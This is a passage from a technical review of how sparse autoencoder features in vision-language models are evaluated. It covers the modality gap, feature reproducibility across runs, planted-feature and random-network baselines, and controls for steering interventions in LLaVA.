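To measure links between modalities, Kaushik and colleagues extended the monosemanticity score to pairs of one image and one text. A separate dual encoder computes the similarity between the images and texts that activate a feature, and a feature active for only one modality scores 0. The score doesn't require paired data.

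The modality gap makes the result hard to interpret. Pach and colleagues report that in CLIP, ImageNet photographs have an average similarity of 0.283 to the right class name and 0.185 to a random one. If similarity is measured with a model like this, a feature that links buses with violins could score 0.185, and a feature that correctly links photographs of buses with the word "bus" might score only 0.283. An average over all features would then rise more when a feature became active for both modalities, even if its images and texts were unrelated, than when they came to match in meaning.

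Comparisons between modalities have a similar problem. Liao and colleagues found average monosemanticity scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and concluded that coherent features are harder to learn for images. Supporting that conclusion would require knowing how similar the judge rates random images to one another, and random texts to one another.

### Training the SAE again

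A coherent feature may still be only one of many that the SAE could have learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. The problem appeared across three language models, two datasets and several types of SAE. TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features, were less stable than older SAEs that use a penalty instead, even at the same sparsity.

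Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses. Papadimitriou and colleagues found a similar limit in vision-language models, where only the most-used features of their SigLIP2 dictionaries reappeared reliably.

The problem is worse for links that connect two features in different modalities. If 30% of image features and 30% of text features reappeared independently, both features in a link would reappear only 9% of the time. Researchers who report matching pairs should therefore test the stability of the pairs as well as of the individual features.

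A feature that one SAE learns may be meaningful even if it is missing from another. One SAE might learn "red buses" and "other buses", while another learns "double-deckers" and "single-deckers", and both dictionaries would describe buses correctly. Good results on other tests don't guarantee that a feature will reappear, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates: "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

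### Planting known features

Nobody knows the true features behind a real model's vectors, but researchers can build artificial vectors from known features and check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built vectors in a 100-dimensional space, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which are unknown for a real model.

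| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some common and some rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the second setting, all four types explained 71% of the variance, so reconstruction did not show how much they had missed. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

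These results are worrying for work on CLIP, where BatchTopK is a popular choice. But the test is hard because it has 32 features per dimension. SAEs on CLIP often have far fewer, so recovery may be easier there. TopK did best here, which is odd because Paulo and Belrose found it the less reproducible type on real language models. One explanation is that real features aren't independent random directions, so an SAE that suits the artificial data may not suit real data.

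Planted features can show that a method fails even under ideal conditions, but their main limit is that success on them doesn't show the method works on a real model. In the image-text version by Dhimoïla and colleagues, for instance, whether rewarding similar codes helped depended on how far apart the researchers had placed the two modalities' directions.

### Random networks and random directions

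A baseline can show whether a good score requires the model to have learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting vectors. For each of 100 features per SAE, a larger language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature, then had to use that description to recognise which words activate it.

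An SAE often did about as well at finding interpretable features in random networks as in trained ones, especially with larger models. It did no better than chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that interpretable features can come from the text itself. Words are sparse and have meanings, and a random network may preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find it.

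Another measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A feature for the single word "bus" is easy to describe but gives little information about what a model has learned.

Other evidence is more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on models of chess games and one on a single-layer language model, in which SAEs did clearly better on trained networks than on random ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that SAEs on Pythia-70m resembled each other more than they resembled SAEs on randomised models. Pythia-70m is small, though, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger difference between trained and random networks at that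 size.

Korznikov and colleagues left the model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the directions of the features stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder that decides when each feature is active did. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report the following overall comparison:

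| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, so a high score on any of these tests is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features. But the partly random SAEs can also learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. Even when all directions are fixed, the encoder can learn which of the more than 70,000 directions to use for each input. So the baselines show that the tests are too easy, but they don't show that trained SAEs contain only noise.

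The third version may also help explain why runs disagree. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that even in ordinary training, many directions stay near their random starting values. If so, different starting values would lead to a different dictionary.

Both groups tested language models only. The nearest multimodal equivalent is the LatentLens test with a barely trained connector, which found few fitting words.

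Random encoders would be a particularly useful baseline for links between images and text. If we replaced all of CLIP's weights with random numbers, one image feature might still respond to large green areas and one text feature to the word "grass". Photographs with large green areas often have captions that mention grass, so the two features would correlate even though the model had never learned to connect images with text. Repeating Lee and colleagues' correlation-based matching with random encoders would show how much of the matching comes from the data alone.

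### Changing a feature and watching the output

An intervention tests whether a feature affects what the model does. Pach and colleagues intervened across modalities by changing features in an image encoder and reading the text that a generative model produced.

They trained an SAE on patch vectors from layer 22 of the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then set one feature $k$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ at every patch and left the other activations as they were:

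$$\hat{x}=b+\alpha\,d_k+\sum_{j\neq k}a_j d_j$$

Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals. In one example, they gave it a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a feature for pencils, the poem began to mention properties of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. In another example, setting a knife feature to a strongly negative value made LLaVA leave out the knives on a chopping board but still describe the strawberries.

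They tested 100 features more systematically, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the outputs. They compared the results with those from difference in means, a standard steering method that subtracts one group's average vector from another's.

| Result | SAE feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Model still follows the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
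| Unwanted concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

SAE features were no better at adding or removing a concept, but they damaged the rest of the answer much less. The changes are therefore less likely to have worked simply by disrupting the model.

In a further check, Pach and colleagues strengthened 1,000 features, one at a time, while LLaVA described a white image in one word. They used CLIP to compare each word with the images that normally activate the feature. The similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259, an increase of about half the gap between random and correct pairs of images and class names. This check is partly circular because the features also come from a CLIP encoder, but the results from GPT-4.1-mini don't have this problem.

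### What a change in the output proves

These experiments show that information in an image vector can change the text in a predictable way. They don't prove that LLaVA normally uses a feature as its label suggests. For example, Pach and colleagues found that a feature responding to golden retrievers can make the model write about any kind of dog. They also found features that respond to a concept but have no clear effect when changed.

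Removing a feature can have side effects because directions overlap. Suppose a "bus" feature has an activation of 0.9, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the model's direction for "red". Removing the feature also reduces the signal for "red" by $0.9\times0.4=0.36$. The model might then stop mentioning the colour, even though the "bus" label is correct.

The SAE's reconstruction can cause changes too. Whatever the SAE failed to rebuild is missing from the vector that LLaVA receives, whichever feature the researchers change. They can compare the edited output with the output from an unedited reconstruction, or apply only the change itself to the original vector:

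$$x'=x+(\alpha-a_k)\,d_k$$

This keeps the part that the SAE left out, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic vector. If a feature's activation never exceeds 5 on real photographs, setting it to 100 at every patch shows how the model responds to activations that real photographs don't produce. Effects that appear within the normal range and grow steadily as the activation increases are better evidence.

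Intervening along random directions of the same length shows how much any change of that size would affect the output. Replacing the chosen feature with another that is about equally strong and common is a stricter control, because it rules out the possibility that any active feature would have the same effect. With this kind of control, Yan and colleagues found that removing features with a modality label hurt accuracy little more than removing random ones. A partly random dictionary is also a useful control, since Korznikov and colleagues found that it allowed targeted changes as well as a trained one did.

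The experiment must also involve the original model. Filus and Pokuciński trained a simple classifier on the SAE's activations, deleted features that mattered for a class, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. The fall shows which features the classifier relied on, but not which ones CLIP or DINOv3 uses.

An intervention that has no effect isn't conclusive either. If two features carry the same information, removing one may change nothing because the other is still there. To check, researchers can remove each feature separately and then both together.

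The most direct test of a link between an image feature and a text feature is to exchange them. If both stand for "bus", adding the text feature's direction at image positions should make the model mention buses, as adding the image feature's direction does. Adding an unrelated text direction that is equally similar to the image direction should not have this effect. Without this control, the experiment might show only that the text and image directions overlap.

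### Limits that all the tests share

Most evidence for links comes from paired data, which reflects how people write captions. If captions for photographs of red double-decker buses often mention London, an image feature for such buses will correlate with a text feature for London. The model may have learned this association, or the correlation may exist only in the test pairs. Photographs of red double-deckers in other cities would help distinguish these two possibilities.

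The methods also leave part of the vectors unexplained. With about 20 active features per image, Pach and colleagues' SAEs explained between 64% and 79% of the variance in CLIP, depending on the layer and the SAE. The unexplained part could contain links that no feature captures. When a right and a wrong caption differ only slightly in similarity, even a small error can reverse their order.

Little of this work goes beyond images and text. Kaushik and colleagues believe they were the first to apply SAEs to a joint embedding space for audio and text. Results for sound may differ, since a music caption often includes the genre or instruments but little about the melody.

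The models are also mostly small and open. Pach and colleagues steered a model with 7 billion parameters, and the random baselines come from models with at most 8 billion. Lee and colleagues' four dual encoders are all public. Researchers need a model's internal vectors to train an SAE or change a feature, and a closed model's ordinary outputs don't include them. Evidence about the closed frontier models of 2026 would therefore have to come from their developers or from outsiders given access by the developers.
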